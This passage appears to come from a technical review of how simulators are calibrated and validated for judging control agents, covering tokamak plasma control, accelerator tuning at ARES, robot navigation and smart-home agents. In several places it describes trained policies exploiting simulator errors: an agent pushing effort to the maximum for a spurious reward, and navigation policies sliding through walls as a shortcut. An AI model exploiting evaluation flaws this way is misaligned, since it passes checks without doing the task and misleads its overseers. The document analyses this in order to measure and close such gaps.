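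The same simulator sometimes needs different parameter values for different purposes. *Inverting an Imperfect Model* (O'Hagan, 2015) describes an object placed in a hot medium that is itself cooling, so the object warms up, reaches a peak and cools again. The simulator has one parameter for the initial heating rate and one for the cooling, but its cooling formula has slightly the wrong shape. A fit to early measurements gives a heating rate of 10.6, close to the true 10, but predicts a peak temperature of 19.4 when the real peak is 12.2. A fit to measurements that run past the peak is better for predicting the peak, at 11.9, even though its heating rate of 12.8 is less accurate.

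### The error that remains after fitting

Before 2001, the usual practice was to fit a simulator's parameters and then predict with the fitted values as though they were correct. Kennedy and O'Hagan, in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, added a term for the error that persists even at the best-fitting values. In the common notation, their model is

y(x) = ρ S(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε

Here y(x) is the measurement at settings x, and S(x, θ) is the simulator's output with parameters θ. In an accelerator, x might be the magnet currents and θ the unknown misalignments. The scale factor ρ multiplies the simulator's output. *A theoretical framework for calibration in computer models* (2015) points out that ρ can be fitted like any other parameter. The noise ε differs from one reading to the next. The *model discrepancy* δ(x) arises from the simplifications in every simulator and varies with the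 settings. Averaging many readings reduces ε but not δ.

A change in θ can compensate for a change in δ. Another of O'Hagan's examples is a machine that turns effort x into work. The simulator is a straight line through the origin, βx. The real machine loses some work to friction and delivers 0.65x / (1 + 0.05x), so the true value of β, its efficiency at very low effort, is 0.65. If an analyst ignores the discrepancy and fits the line to measurements between 0.1 and 4, the estimate settles at 0.565. Going from 11 measurements to 91 moves the estimate only from 0.562 to 0.571 but cuts its standard deviation from 0.029 to 0.012, so the analyst becomes more confident in a wrong value.

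Adding a discrepancy term removes the false confidence but doesn't recover the true slope, because any slope will fit if the correction makes up the difference:

| Effort x | Real output | True slope (0.65x) plus correction | Fitted slope (0.565x) plus correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.18 | 1.30 − 0.12 | 1.13 + 0.05 |
| 4 | 2.17 | 2.60 − 0.43 | 2.26 − 0.09 |
| 10 (no data) | 4.33 | 6.50 | 5.65 |

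Both versions reproduce the measurements at 2 and 4, but no measurements determine the correction at 10. If the correction is modelled as a Gaussian process centred on zero, a common choice, it shrinks towards zero far from the data and the prediction returns to the line alone. The two versions then disagree by 0.85 at 10. Both predictions are far too high, and the one from the version with the true slope is worse.

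To predict better at new settings, the analyst has to know something about the discrepancy. Friction causes no loss at zero effort and a larger loss as effort rises. Suppose the analyst keeps the slope of 0.65, assumes that the loss grows with the square of the effort, and fits that curve to the loss at an effort of 4. The estimated loss at 10 is then 2.71 and the prediction is 3.79, the closest of the three. The improvement comes from the assumption about friction, because a modest set of measurements between 0 and 4 shows hardly any curve.

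Newer methods also rely on outside knowledge. Li and Xiong (2026), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation*, separate the discrepancy that would remain at the true parameter values from the discrepancy caused by wrong values. To make the split unique, the user has to specify in advance the average of the remaining discrepancy over chosen ranges of settings, with zero as the default. For mirrors used in chip-making, they report accurate predictions at temperatures far above those in the fitting data. But if the true average isn't zero, the default can bias the parameter estimates, as in the straight-line fit.

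Extrapolation is hard to avoid when a simulator is used to judge an agent, because the agent chooses the settings and can leave the range where the developers fitted the simulator unless they restrict its choices.

### Replayed commands and live controllers

In an *open-loop check*, developers feed the simulator commands recorded on the instrument and compare the simulated measurements with the recorded ones. In a *closed-loop check*, a controller uses the simulated measurements to choose its own commands, and developers compare the run with a real one under the same controller.

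An open-loop check tests a simulator only on commands that someone has already given. If the friction machine's operators have never gone above an effort of 4, the fitted line, 0.565x, predicts the work in their records to within 0.1. Suppose an agent is then trained in this simulator with efforts of up to 20 allowed, and its reward is the work done minus 0.4 for each unit of effort. Every extra unit of effort adds 0.165 to the simulated reward, so the agent learns to use the maximum, for a reward of 3.3. On the real machine, that effort produces 6.5 units of work and a penalty of 8, so the reward is −1.5. The best effort on the real machine is about 5.5. Training reinforces whatever scores well in the simulator, so the agent can exploit the simulator's error without any knowledge of it.

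A replay can also miss timing errors. If the simulator omits a one-millisecond delay, the simulated version of a slow recorded ramp shifts by that much and hardly looks different. But on the real instrument, the delay means a fast controller reacts to stale readings, so it may overshoot and start to oscillate.

For an unstable plasma, a long replay of recorded voltages can fail even with a good simulator. The voltages corrected the real plasma's small movements, but the simulated plasma moves slightly differently. If vertical errors grow by a factor of e every 5 milliseconds, a starting error of 0.1 mm becomes 5.5 mm after 20 milliseconds and, in theory, over two metres after 50. A closed-loop check is more informative here because the controller can correct the simulated plasma's own movements.

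Feedback can also hide a simulator's faults. In *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning*, Choi, Nam and Seo (2026) trained a policy on one simulated plasma and tested it, without further training, on two others with different heat transport, density and beam absorption. The policy had to hold the plasma's stored energy and its safety factor, a measure of how the field lines twist, at chosen values. The three plasmas gave different results at the same actuator settings. Yet the policy's error was 3.2 per cent on the training plasma and only 5.3 and 4.3 per cent on the others, because it kept adjusting until the readings came close to the targets. (The target lists differed, so these figures cannot be used to rank the three plasmas.) Many of the larger errors occurred where an actuator had reached its limit and the policy could not correct any further.

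The policy can correct only errors that show up in its measurements. In another test, Choi and colleagues added 50 MJ to the stored-energy reading. The policy brought the reading back to within 4 MJ of the 270 MJ target, which left the true energy at about 223 MJ. In a simulator, the developer can score the policy on the true energy, but on a real tokamak a run like this would look like a success unless a separate instrument measured the energy.

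Until a new agent has run on the machine, a closed-loop check has to use the existing controller. The check therefore covers the conditions that controller produces, but a new agent may produce others.

### Holding the plasma in place at EXL-50U

In *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (August 2026), Xing, Ma and colleagues at the Chinese company ENN describe how they built and checked a simulator for this kind of agent. The tokamak is shaped more like a cored apple than a ring. In one series of 251 discharges, 95 ended in disruptions, and loss of vertical position caused 77 per cent of those. The team trained a policy to prevent this loss by reading the plasma's height and setting the voltage of one control coil. The policy's reward at each step is the reduction in the plasma's distance from the midplane.

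The simulator uses a linear model that treats the plasma as a rigid body and calculates the currents in the coils, the vessel and the plasma. The model is valid only near one plasma state, so every 10 milliseconds the simulator replaces it with a new one computed from the magnetic equilibrium of a real discharge at that moment. Between replacements the simulated plasma responds freely to the coil, but the sequence of models follows the recorded discharge whatever the agent does.

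The team checked the simulator by running the tokamak's own PID controller in it and comparing 200 milliseconds of the result with the real record. A PID controller sets the voltage from the present error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change. The test covered two discharges, #16911 and #17567, and the plasma's vertical instability grew faster in the second. In the plain simulation of #17567, the plasma tended to make large excursions or escape control, although the real plasma had stayed bounded.

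The team made two corrections to the simulation. It multiplied the simulated position reading by a gain, 2.6 for #16911 and 2.3 for #17567. It also added coloured noise, in which each error carries over part of the previous one (76 and 80 per cent respectively). The random part of this noise was nearly twice as large for #17567 as for #16911. With both corrections, the simulation of #17567 stayed bounded and oscillated about as much as the real plasma. The match for #16911 also improved.

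Xing and colleagues call this verification, but in the terms used above it is partly calibration, because they set the gain and the noise separately for each discharge. Some of the agreement therefore comes from the fitting. Applying the corrections from #16911 unchanged to #17567 would have been a cleaner validation.

The size of the gain also needs an explanation. The PID controller acts on the reading, so multiplying the reading by 2.3 makes the controller respond 2.3 times as strongly to a given movement, which may be what rescued #17567. The team attributes the gain to a mismatch in the position measurement. But the voltages and readings could look much the same if the coil moves the plasma more than the model assumes, and a fit to them would not separate the two causes. The causes would differ in how far the plasma actually moves, and so in how close it comes to the wall.

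Next, the team trained or designed each new controller on the simulated plasma from #17567 and tested it on one rebuilt from #16235. The target height rose by 50 mm and returned within 250 ms. The controllers included a linear quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard controller calculated from a simplified model of the plasma. The team also tested the LQR and the policy with an added integral term, which builds up a correction while an error persists.

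| Controller | Time-weighted error (10⁻⁵ m·s²) | Largest error (mm) | Typical voltage (V, root mean square) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PID | 6.67 | 37.9 | 35.7 |
| LQR | 96.07 | 51.2 | 37.7 |
| LQR with integral term | 9.20 | 37.9 | 36.8 |
| Policy | 14.14 | 36.8 | 24.4 |
| Policy with integral term | 3.06 | 36.8 | 30.3 |

The plain policy had about twice the PID controller's time-weighted error but used a third less voltage. The version with the integral term had less than half the PID's error. It also followed the same target on four reconstructed discharges without retraining, with time-weighted errors between 2.0 and 3.1.

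These tests show that the policy hadn't just fitted one discharge. They are weaker evidence about the simulator's accuracy, because all four reconstructions use the same rigid-plasma equations and would share any error in them. The comparisons also all used the same set of measurement errors, including a gain of 1.2 and a delay of 1 millisecond, and this set differed from both of the sets matched to the real records.

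The policy then controlled the real plasma in more than ten discharges and kept it stable in every controlled period. For seven of these discharges, Xing and colleagues compared the 100 milliseconds before the takeover, under PID control, with the 100 milliseconds after it. Both controllers usually stayed within 1 to 5 mm of the target on average, and the policy used less voltage in all seven. If neither controller had an advantage, this seven-out-of-seven result would happen by chance less than 1 per cent of the time. But PID always went first, so a steady change in the plasma could produce the same pattern.

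The simulator correctly indicated that the policy would hold the plasma about as well as PID while using less voltage. However, the real discharges tested an easier task, because the plasma only had to stay at the midplane. In discharge #20177, the policy did well for 100 milliseconds while the plasma current was nearly constant. Then the current began to fall, the plasma drifted from the midplane, and its oscillations grew. The results therefore support using the simulator to judge control at steady current, but provide little support for using it to judge control during the ramp-down.

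### Predicting the ramp-down at TCV

The ramp-down, when operators reduce the current to end a discharge, is hard to simulate because many plasma properties change at once. It is also dangerous. On the European tokamak JET, raising the current from 3 to 3.5 million amperes increased the share of discharges that disrupted from about 20 to about 50 per cent, and most disruptions in that campaign came in the final phase. In *Learning plasma dynamics and robust rampdown trajectories with predict-first experiments at TCV*, Wang, Pau and colleagues (2025) tested a simulator of this phase by predicting key quantities before running the discharges.

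Their simulator combines equations for the plasma's energy and particle content with neural networks for the poorly understood terms. To train it, the team started it from the recorded initial state of each discharge, gave it the recorded actions, and adjusted its parameters to reduce the difference between its output and the measurements. The training set had 311 discharges from TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne, but only five had the high plasma pressure the team wanted to study. On 131 other discharges, errors in the main quantities were mostly within tens of per cent. The team then refined part of the model on 44 low-current discharges and held none back for testing, which made the later predictions a more important check.

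Reinforcement learning in this simulator produced a schedule for the current, the plasma's shape and the heating power. Operators programmed the schedule into the control system in advance, so the schedule did not change in response to the plasma during the discharge.

In discharge #81751, which used an early schedule, the gap between the plasma and the inner wall deviated slightly from the plan. The growth rate of the vertical instability rose about tenfold, and the plasma was soon out of control. The training had assumed that the gap would follow the plan exactly, and the schedule would have been tolerable if it had. A replay could easily miss this problem because the simulator takes the gap as an input, so a good match does not show how accurately the tokamak will follow a planned gap. The team added random gap errors to the training, a form of domain randomisation. A later discharge,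 #82875, had similar deviations without a large rise in the growth rate.

On the last day, the team ran two discharges at the familiar current of 140,000 amperes and two at 170,000, a level for which it had no ramp-down data in this high-pressure regime. The team had predicted a range of outcomes for each case. At the higher current, discharge #82878 stayed mostly within the predicted range, and the predictions for stored energy and density were good. The largest errors came from poor control of the plasma's shape, and the plasma also left its high-confinement state earlier than predicted. Discharge #82877 departed further from the predictions because a heating beam failed and an instability that the simulator did not include was present at the start.

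All four discharges ended safely, below the target current. This is weaker evidence for the simulator than the match in #82878, because #82877 also ended safely but departed from its prediction. Making a prediction in advance rules out later tuning to the result, and the EXL-50U comparison could not rule that out. The predicted range must still be reasonably narrow, because almost any result would fall inside a wide one. Two discharges at one new current support a small extrapolation, which is all Wang and colleagues claim.

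### Fidelity and speed

The TCV schedules were fairly simple. Wang and colleagues suggest that the fast simulator, which runs about 10,000 ramp-downs a second, may have mattered more than the learning algorithm, and that a human expert with access to it might have found similar schedules. A more detailed simulator would probably have been slower and allowed fewer trials, so more fidelity is not automatically better, even if the extra detail is correct.

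The accelerator code Cheetah is an early example of trading fidelity for speed. It leaves out space charge, the mutual repulsion of the electrons, along with other effects. *Accelerating Linear Beam Dynamics Simulations for Machine Learning Applications* (Stein, Kaiser and colleagues, 2022) compared Cheetah with established codes on the ARES section that contains the five magnets. The first two columns of times below are derived from the paper's measurements. The last assumes a test of 300 trials with 50 steps each.

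| Code | One step | Six million training steps | 15,000 test steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ASTRA, with space charge | 609 s | 116 years | 106 days |
| Ocelot, with space charge | 24.6 s | 4.7 years | 4.3 days |
| Ocelot, without space charge | 0.247 s | 17 days | 1 hour |
| Cheetah, fastest mode | 0.00027 s | 27 minutes | 4 seconds |

Across 125 magnet settings, Cheetah's results differed by 0.5 to 5 per cent from those of Ocelot with space charge included. This comparison would not reveal any errors the two programs share, and it used a very small charge at fairly high energy, where repulsion between the electrons matters least. Cheetah was still accurate enough for the ARES task, and the trained policy worked on the real accelerator.

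Stein and colleagues also suggested that the policy may have done well partly because the simulator was less accurate. They cited work on a robot hand whose developers had added random disturbances to the simulation. But unlike random disturbances, which vary between runs, an effect the simulator omits is absent from every run, and a policy can come to depend on that absence. Testing the suggestion would require training the same policy in a more accurate simulator and comparing the two versions of the policy on the accelerator, and they report no such comparison.

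In robot navigation, Truong and colleagues similarly argued in 2022 that lower-fidelity simulation can improve a robot's real-world performance, according to Chua, Scicluna and Paul (2026) in *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2*. One possible reason is that a detailed but wrong simulation gives a policy more false regularities to exploit. Chua and colleagues also cite earlier navigation policies that learned shortcuts through space a real robot could not enter.

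Their own experiment does not test Truong's claim, because they did not vary the simulator's fidelity, but it does show which details mattered on one robot. The four-legged robot searched a university floor for objects and succeeded in 30 of 66 trials (45 per cent), compared with 54 per cent in a simulator built on photorealistic scans of buildings. In two trials an operator stopped it as it tried to walk through glass. Its depth camera had a range of 3 metres, while the simulated one reached 5, and motion blur made its object detector miss large objects. A better model of the camera might have helped with these problems, but more realistic furniture would not have.

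The tokamak results also favour making particular parts of a simulator more accurate. At EXL-50U, correcting the reading's gain and noise changed a simulated loss of control into a bounded oscillation, with no change to the plasma equations. At DIII-D, Sonker and colleagues recovered much of the performance lost to noisy measurements by imitating the real-time signals. The LQR at EXL-50U came from a model with two variables instead of 386, and adding an integral term removed about 90 per cent of its time-weighted error in the cross-discharge test. Adding the term took far less work than building a more detailed model, although it would not help with an omitted delay or an actuator at its limit.

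A simulator can also be slower if it is used to judge an agent rather than train one. Training on Ocelot with space charge would take years, but the test in the table would take just over four days on one computer, and less if several computers shared the trials. A developer can therefore train an agent in Cheetah and test it in Ocelot. Using a second simulator also makes it harder for the agent to pass by exploiting a quirk of the first, unless both share that quirk.

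## How the gap between simulated and real behaviour is measured

Checking a simulator against recorded data shows how well it predicts the machine, but not how much worse a given agent will do there, because an agent can compensate for some of the simulator's errors and exploit others. To measure that difference, a team has to run the same agent in the simulator and on the machine. It can then compare average scores, the ranking of several agents, or the individual cases that the agent passed. The right comparison depends on the decision the team has to make. A group with beam time for only one of five agents needs a reliable ranking, whereas someone approving unattended operation needs to know whether an agent that passes a case in simulation will also pass it on the machine.

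### Three measures that can disagree

Suppose two tuning agents each attempt four cases on a real accelerator, passing a case if the final beam error is below 40 µm. The agents also attempt the same cases, in the same order, in three simulators.

| | Agent A's errors (µm) | Agent B's errors (µm) | Averages, A and B | Verdicts that match the machine | Simulated passes that fail on the machine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
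| Real accelerator | 20, 30, 50, 60 | 30, 50, 60, 80 | 40 and 55 | | |
| Simulator that halves every error | 10, 15, 25, 30 | 15, 25, 30, 40 | 20 and 27.5 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 7 |
| Simulator that mixes up easy and hard cases | 60, 50, 30, 20 | 80, 60, 50, 30 | 40 and 55 | 2 of 8 | 3 of 3 |
| Simulator that misjudges how bad the failures are | 30, 35, 80, 95 | 35, 45, 50, 50 | 60 and 45 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 3 |

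The simulator that halves every error greatly overstates how well the agents perform, but it ranks them correctly. The simulator that mixes up the cases gets the averages and the ranking right, but every case that passes in simulation fails on the real machine. The last simulator gets all eight pass-or-fail verdicts right but ranks the worse agent first.

The difference in averages is the easiest of these measures to compute, but it is also easy to quote misleadingly because its size depends on the scale. In *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Zhou, Tavallaie and colleagues (2026) built a low-cost test platform on which an agent plays video games through a real camera and an emulated keyboard. They report that a simulation-trained agent's performance fell by 1,160 per cent relative to human level. The fall can exceed 100 per cent because it is divided by the human score, not the agent's own simulated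 score. At an accelerator, a result that worsens by 20 µm becomes six times as large if the agent scored 4 µm in simulation, but grows by only about 44 per cent if it scored 45 µm.

### Does the simulator pick the right agent?

Of the groups discussed here, robotics researchers were the first to measure whether simulated and real tests rank methods in the same order. *Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2019; journal version 2020) argued that a simulator should be judged by this agreement rather than by its realism. If method A beats method B both in simulation and on the robot, the simulator is useful for research even if it looks crude.

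They scanned a laboratory room in three arrangements of cardboard obstacles, loaded the scans into a simulator called Habitat, and sent nine navigation policies along the same routes in both places. This took 810 runs. The real half needed about 40 hours of robot time, and the simulated half can run in under a minute. Each policy gives one pair of numbers, its simulated score s and its real score r, and the team calculated the ordinary Pearson correlation across the nine pairs:

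sim-to-real correlation = covariance(s, r) / (standard deviation of s × standard deviation of r)

A value of 1 means that the points lie on a rising straight line, and a value near 0 means that simulated and real scores have little or no linear relationship.

The correlation between how often policies reached their goal in simulation and on the robot was only 0.18 when the simulator was set up as for a public competition in 2019. Nearly all the policies succeeded almost every time in simulation, so their simulated success rates barely differed, while their success rates on the robot varied widely. The correlation was 0.60 for a second score, which also rewards short paths. Even with that score, 9 of the 36 possible pairs of policies changed order between simulator and robot.

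Much of the trouble came from how the simulator handled collisions. A simulated robot that hit a wall slid along it, and the software measured its path as a straight line, even where that line passed through the wall. The policies had learned to use this as a shortcut, but the real robot stopped when it touched something. One policy scored 0.80 in the competition simulator and 0.58 on the robot. When the team turned sliding off, its simulated score fell to 0.44.

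Turning sliding off and choosing the best noise level raised the correlations to 0.84 for success and 0.88 for the path score, and cut the reversals to five. But Kadian and colleagues tried 22 combinations of settings and kept the one with the highest correlation for these nine policies in this room, so the improved figures are a result of calibration rather than validation. Tests with new policies or in another room would have shown how much of the improvement lasts. The best noise level was zero, although real robots do not move exactly as commanded, and the team suspects its noise model was wrong.

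Later robotics studies have reported better and worse agreement. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) reports a correlation of −0.475 between performance on a standard simulated benchmark and on real robots, and 0.895 once the simulation reproduced the real set-up. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 for picking up objects, using 752 real trials, with wider uncertainty for opening and closing things.

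Such high values are less reassuring for instruments than they look. Pearson's correlation ignores any constant offset or scaling, so a simulator that halves every error would still score 1. The correlation also tends to be high when the agents range from very poor to excellent. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026), which concerns robot policies that act on images and written instructions, warns that the correlation becomes unstable when the policies have similar real success rates. An accelerator group choosing between two or three good agents faces the same problem.

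Spearman's correlation uses only the rank order, while the mean maximum rank violation also accounts for how much wrongly ranked policies differ in real performance. *SimFoundry* (2026) describes calculating it by comparing each policy with every other policy that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it. The largest real difference in performance among those pairs is that policy's violation, or zero if there are no such pairs, and the measure is the average violation over all policies. Swapping two policies that differ by 50 µm on the machine therefore adds much more to the measure than swapping two that differ by 1 µm, which adds almost nothing.

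### The ARES study

Kaiser and colleagues compared a learned policy with a Bayesian optimiser on a five-magnet task at the ARES accelerator. They released the study as a preprint in June 2023 and published the final version in July 2024. The policy came from work they had published in 2022, so the methods compared are now several years old. Both methods attempted 300 simulated trials of 150 steps each.

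Beam time allowed only 22 trials on the accelerator, using target beams from the simulated set. The team spread the trials over nine days within an 82-day period. For each target, they ran the policy and the optimiser back to back, with 50 steps for the policy and 75 for the optimiser.

In simulation, the policy's median error was 4 µm and the optimiser's was 45 µm, and the policy did better in 96 per cent of the trials. On the machine, the medians were 24 and 44 µm, and the policy did better in 13 of the 22 trials. This is much weaker evidence that the policy is more accurate, because if the two methods were evenly matched, the policy would still win at least 13 of 22 trials about a quarter of the time. The policy's speed advantage carried over to the machine better than its accuracy advantage. In trials that came within 40 µm of the target, the policy took a median of 12 steps on the machine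 and the optimiser took 45.

Taken at face value, these medians mean that the policy did 20 µm worse on the machine than in simulation, while the optimiser did no worse. Kaiser and colleagues draw roughly that conclusion. They attribute part of the policy's decline to the diagnostic screen, and in their preprint they add that the policy may have slightly overfitted to the simulator.

The screen resolves only about 20 µm, whereas the simulator calculates the beam exactly. Even a perfect beam could show an error of about 20 µm on the real screen, so 24 µm may be close to the best measurable result. The simulated score would have been fairer if the computed beam had first been passed through a model of the screen and camera.

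The claim that the optimiser lost nothing depends on which simulation serves as the comparison. At the start of each day on the accelerator, the team centred the beam in the quadrupoles, because otherwise the beam could start off the screen, where the optimiser gets no useful signal. The main simulated trials included no such alignment, and their screen had no edges. The team also ran the 300 trials with the alignment and with the camera's real field of view:

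| Conditions | Policy: median error | Policy: trials within 40 µm | Optimiser: median error | Optimiser: trials within 40 µm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulator, no alignment, unlimited screen | 4 µm | 92% | 45 µm | 43% |
| Simulator, beam aligned, real field of view | 4 µm | 95% | 23 µm | 85% |
| Accelerator, beam aligned | 24 µm | 55% | 44 µm | 45% |

The middle row matches the real conditions more closely. Compared with that row, the policy's median error on the machine was 20 µm higher and the optimiser's was 21 µm higher, and both success rates were 40 percentage points lower. The optimiser seemed unaffected because it started from an easier position on the machine, which offset its losses. The 96 per cent win rate also comes from the unaligned trials, so comparing it with 13 of 22 exaggerates how much the move to the machine narrowed the gap between the two methods.

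Even this comparison isn't exact, because both methods had fewer steps on the accelerator. The shorter limit hardly affects the policy, which typically reached its target within about ten steps. The optimiser was still improving late in many runs, so part of its 21 µm probably comes from having 75 steps instead of 150.

The figures also depend on when in a run the team reads the error. The doctoral thesis *Reinforcement Learning and Differentiable Simulations for Autonomous Tuning and Control* (Kaiser, 2025) reports both the smallest error during each run, which gives the 24 and 44 µm figures, and the error at the last step. At the last step on the accelerator, the medians were 34 µm for the policy and 251 µm for the optimiser, which keeps exploring after it has found a good setting.

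An operator would normally return to the optimiser's best setting, so the smaller figure is more useful for tuning. Doing so restores the same beam in the simulator but only approximately on the machine, where noise, drift and hysteresis changed the error by up to 42 µm.

The choice of reading can even reverse a ranking. In simulation, Bayesian optimisation beat extremum seeking by 45 µm to 81 µm on the best beam seen, and lost to it by 566 µm to 145 µm on the last one. (For the policy's mean error on the accelerator, the article gives 29 µm and the thesis 49 µm, apparently for the same trials. The medians agree, so they are the safer figures.)

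All these numbers describe a policy that had already worked on the accelerator. Many of the group's earlier policies did well in simulation, but some of those did not work at all on the real machine. The optimiser went through a similar selection. Versions tuned to exploit good readings, with little exploration, were faster and better in the simulator but failed on the accelerator. The article doesn't count these failures. For a new policy that has only passed in simulation, the gap is therefore probably larger, on average, than the 20 µm measured for this one.

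### Three policies from the same recipe

Kaiser has since reported a larger test that makes ranking easier to study. The group trained three policies with the same settings but different random seeds, tested them on the 300 simulated trials, and then repeated the first 200 on the accelerator, with 30 steps each. The first policy's simulated results match those of the policy in the 2024 study.

| | Median final error, simulator | Median final error, accelerator | Error over the whole run, simulator | Error over the whole run, accelerator | Within 40 µm, simulator | Within 40 µm, accelerator |
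| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy 1 | 7 µm | 28 µm | 124 µm | 323 µm | 92% | 66% |
| Policy 2 | 10 µm | 29 µm | 118 µm | 344 µm | 91% | 61% |
| Policy 3 | 6 µm | 51 µm | 117 µm | 357 µm | 89% | 45% |

The policy with the lowest median final error in simulation had the highest on the machine. The Pearson correlation between simulated and real error is −0.67, and the mean maximum rank violation is about 23 µm. In the same runs, the order of the policies reverses completely if they are ranked by error over the whole run, which also reflects speed, but does not change if they are ranked by success rate.

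The simulated differences, a few micrometres or three percentage points, are too small to support any ranking, so they do not show that success rate is the better guide. The policies did differ on the real accelerator, which the simulation failed to predict. Kaiser calls the real differences marginal because they lie within the standard deviation of the results, but the standard deviation describes the spread between single trials, and an average over many trials is much more precise. If each policy ran all 200 trials, the difference between 66 and 45 per cent is more than four standard errors, which makes chance an unlikely explanation. The state of the accelerator could still be responsible if the policies ran on different days.

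A successful transfer from simulator to machine is evidence only about the trained network that was tested. A policy retrained with the same code and a new seed needs its own test on the machine.

The thesis also compares the three policies with two expert operators on one real target. The operators had a lower median error (39 µm, against 60 µm for the policies) but took longer on average (18 minutes, against 1.1 minutes). A simulator test that counts steps would not capture part of this difference in time, because operators can change a magnet about once a second while the policies have to wait 10 to 20 seconds between steps. Kaiser later trained policies for three other sections of ARES and policies meant to work with many magnet layouts. The results for these come from simulation, so the gap between their simulated and real behaviour is still unknown.

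### Whether a pass survives

ARES can't show which simulated passes would have failed on the machine, because nobody could reproduce the simulated hidden state on it. The average pass rates give only the minimum number of such failures. If 95 per cent of cases pass in simulation and 55 per cent pass on the machine, at least 40 of every 95 simulated passes must fail on the machine. To find out which ones, a team has to run the same cases in both places.

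Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SimVerity*, did this in August 2026 for software agents that operate a smart home. They define two quantities. Let V be the verdict on a case, pass or fail:

verdict fidelity = P(V in simulator = V on real system)

false clearance risk = P(V on real system = fail | V in simulator = pass)

A false clearance is a case that passes in the simulator but fails on the real system. False clearance risk is the share of simulator passes that are false clearances. Verdict fidelity also accounts for the less dangerous error, in which a case fails in the simulator but passes on the real system. In the example at the start of this section, the simulator that halves every error has a verdict fidelity of 50 per cent and a false clearance risk of 57 per cent.

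A third verdict, *abstain*, covers cases where the evidence is missing or unreliable. The team excludes these cases from both probabilities but still has to report how many there were. Otherwise, a simulator that rarely gives a pass, or a tester who discards inconvenient trials, could show near-perfect agreement.

Judging real behaviour requires an independent instrument, which the team calls a witness. They used a camera pointed at the lights. Its readings could count as evidence only if the difference in brightness between on and off exceeded both a fixed minimum and 20 times the typical scatter of the readings. The camera failed such checks in several sessions because the daylight changed, and the team discarded those sessions.

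### The same lights, four verdicts

In the main test, a fixed script switched a light on or off in 240 trials, all of which passed in a simulator called SimuHome. The team repeated the trials in a real home and judged each one in four ways. All 240 failed when checked at the moment the software returned from the command and treated it as complete. The state that the home's software reported after a set delay was wrong in 20 trials. A camera showed 42 failures at short delays. No trials failed once the lights had settled.

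The camera's failures all occurred when the light was switched off, with delays of up to a quarter of a second. The simulated light goes out at once, but a real one takes a moment to receive the command and dim. The false clearance risk for these trials is therefore 100, 8, 17.5 or 0 per cent, depending on when and how someone checks.

The pattern was similar in other trials:

| Trials | Wrong reported state | Failures seen by camera at short delays | Failures once settled |
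| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Light switched by fixed script | 20 of 240 | 42 of 240 | 0 of 240 |
| Door sensor switches lamp, first group | 12 of 36 | 7 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Door sensor switches lamp, second group | 41 of 96 | 31 of 96 | 0 of 96 |
| Light switched by live agent | 4 of 32 | 12 of 32 | 0 of 32 |

In the door-sensor trials, the passes came from the home's real software connected to virtual devices, not from SimuHome. The trials tested whether the team could predict false clearances on a physical path it had not yet measured. The team used earlier trials to estimate the risk of failure for each combination of property, direction or stage of the action, and path through the system. With k failures among n passes, the estimate is (k + ½)/(n + 1), so nine passes with no failures give a risk of 5 per cent instead of zero. Where a combination had no earlier data, the team used the estimate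 for a broader category. It fixed all these estimates before running the door-sensor trials.

The Brier score measures the accuracy of predicted failure risks. It is the average squared difference between each predicted risk and the outcome (1 for a failure, 0 for none), so a lower score is better.

| Prediction | First group, 3 sessions | Second group, 8 sessions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trust the pass (1 per cent risk) | 0.191 | 0.317 |
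| Failure rate by path and delay only | 0.162 | 0.200 |
| Lookup of past delays by device and action | 0.164 | 0.034 |
| Risk profile | 0.111 | 0.088 |

The profile beat the rate by path and delay in all eleven sessions. But the simple lookup beat the profile in seven of the eight sessions in the second group, where the team controlled the room's light with curtains and conditions hardly changed. Zhan and colleagues suggest that remembering past results works best when conditions stay the same, and that the profile's broader categories help when they shift. The first group, which had natural light, supports this idea only weakly, because the profile's lead over the lookup there was within the uncertainty.

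The eleven wins are also weaker evidence than they seem, because all the sessions took place in one home and six of the eight in the second group produced the same sequence of twelve outcomes. Those eight sessions therefore amount to far fewer than eight independent tests.

### A second simulator and live agents

Testing in a second simulator can fail to reveal the first one's errors, as the smart-home results show. The team ran 160 of the light trials through another simulator, S5-HES, which advances in steps of 100 milliseconds and so could not give a result for the 40 trials with a 50-millisecond delay. In the other 120, its results always matched SimuHome's, but the camera recorded a different outcome in 21 of them.

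Requiring both simulators to pass a case lowered the visible false clearance risk from 18.75 to 17.5 per cent. The improvement came entirely from dropping the 40 trials, a quarter of the set, and not from detecting a failure. Neither simulator reproduced the delay, so their agreement added no evidence about it. Similarly, testing an ARES policy in Ocelot could reveal the effect of electron repulsion, which Cheetah omits, but not the effect of incorrect magnet positions entered into both simulators.

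The fixed scripts guaranteed that the simulator and the home received the same commands. A language-model agent chooses its own commands, and if it chooses differently in the simulator and the home, the verdicts can't be meaningfully compared. The team therefore required at least 80 per cent of an agent's runs to match the planned actions. An agent that first plans and then executes matched them in all 32 runs, and its results are in the last row of the table of failures. In those runs, the camera image came 0.4 to 0.7 seconds later than requested, which can only have hidden short-lived failures.

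A second agent, which alternates between reasoning and acting, matched 23 runs, did something different in six, and took no action in three. It failed the requirement twice, on the same trials, so the team reported no false clearance risk for it.

In simulator-only tests with one local model, the off-the-shelf agent program Hermes matched every run, while two custom-built loops matched between 52 and 88 per cent of runs. Switching one of those loops to a different model, provider and serving software raised its share to 100 per cent, but because all three changed together, the effect of each is unknown. Each result therefore applies to the whole configuration, and a team should repeat the test after changing any part of it.

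### Fixing the moment and the channel

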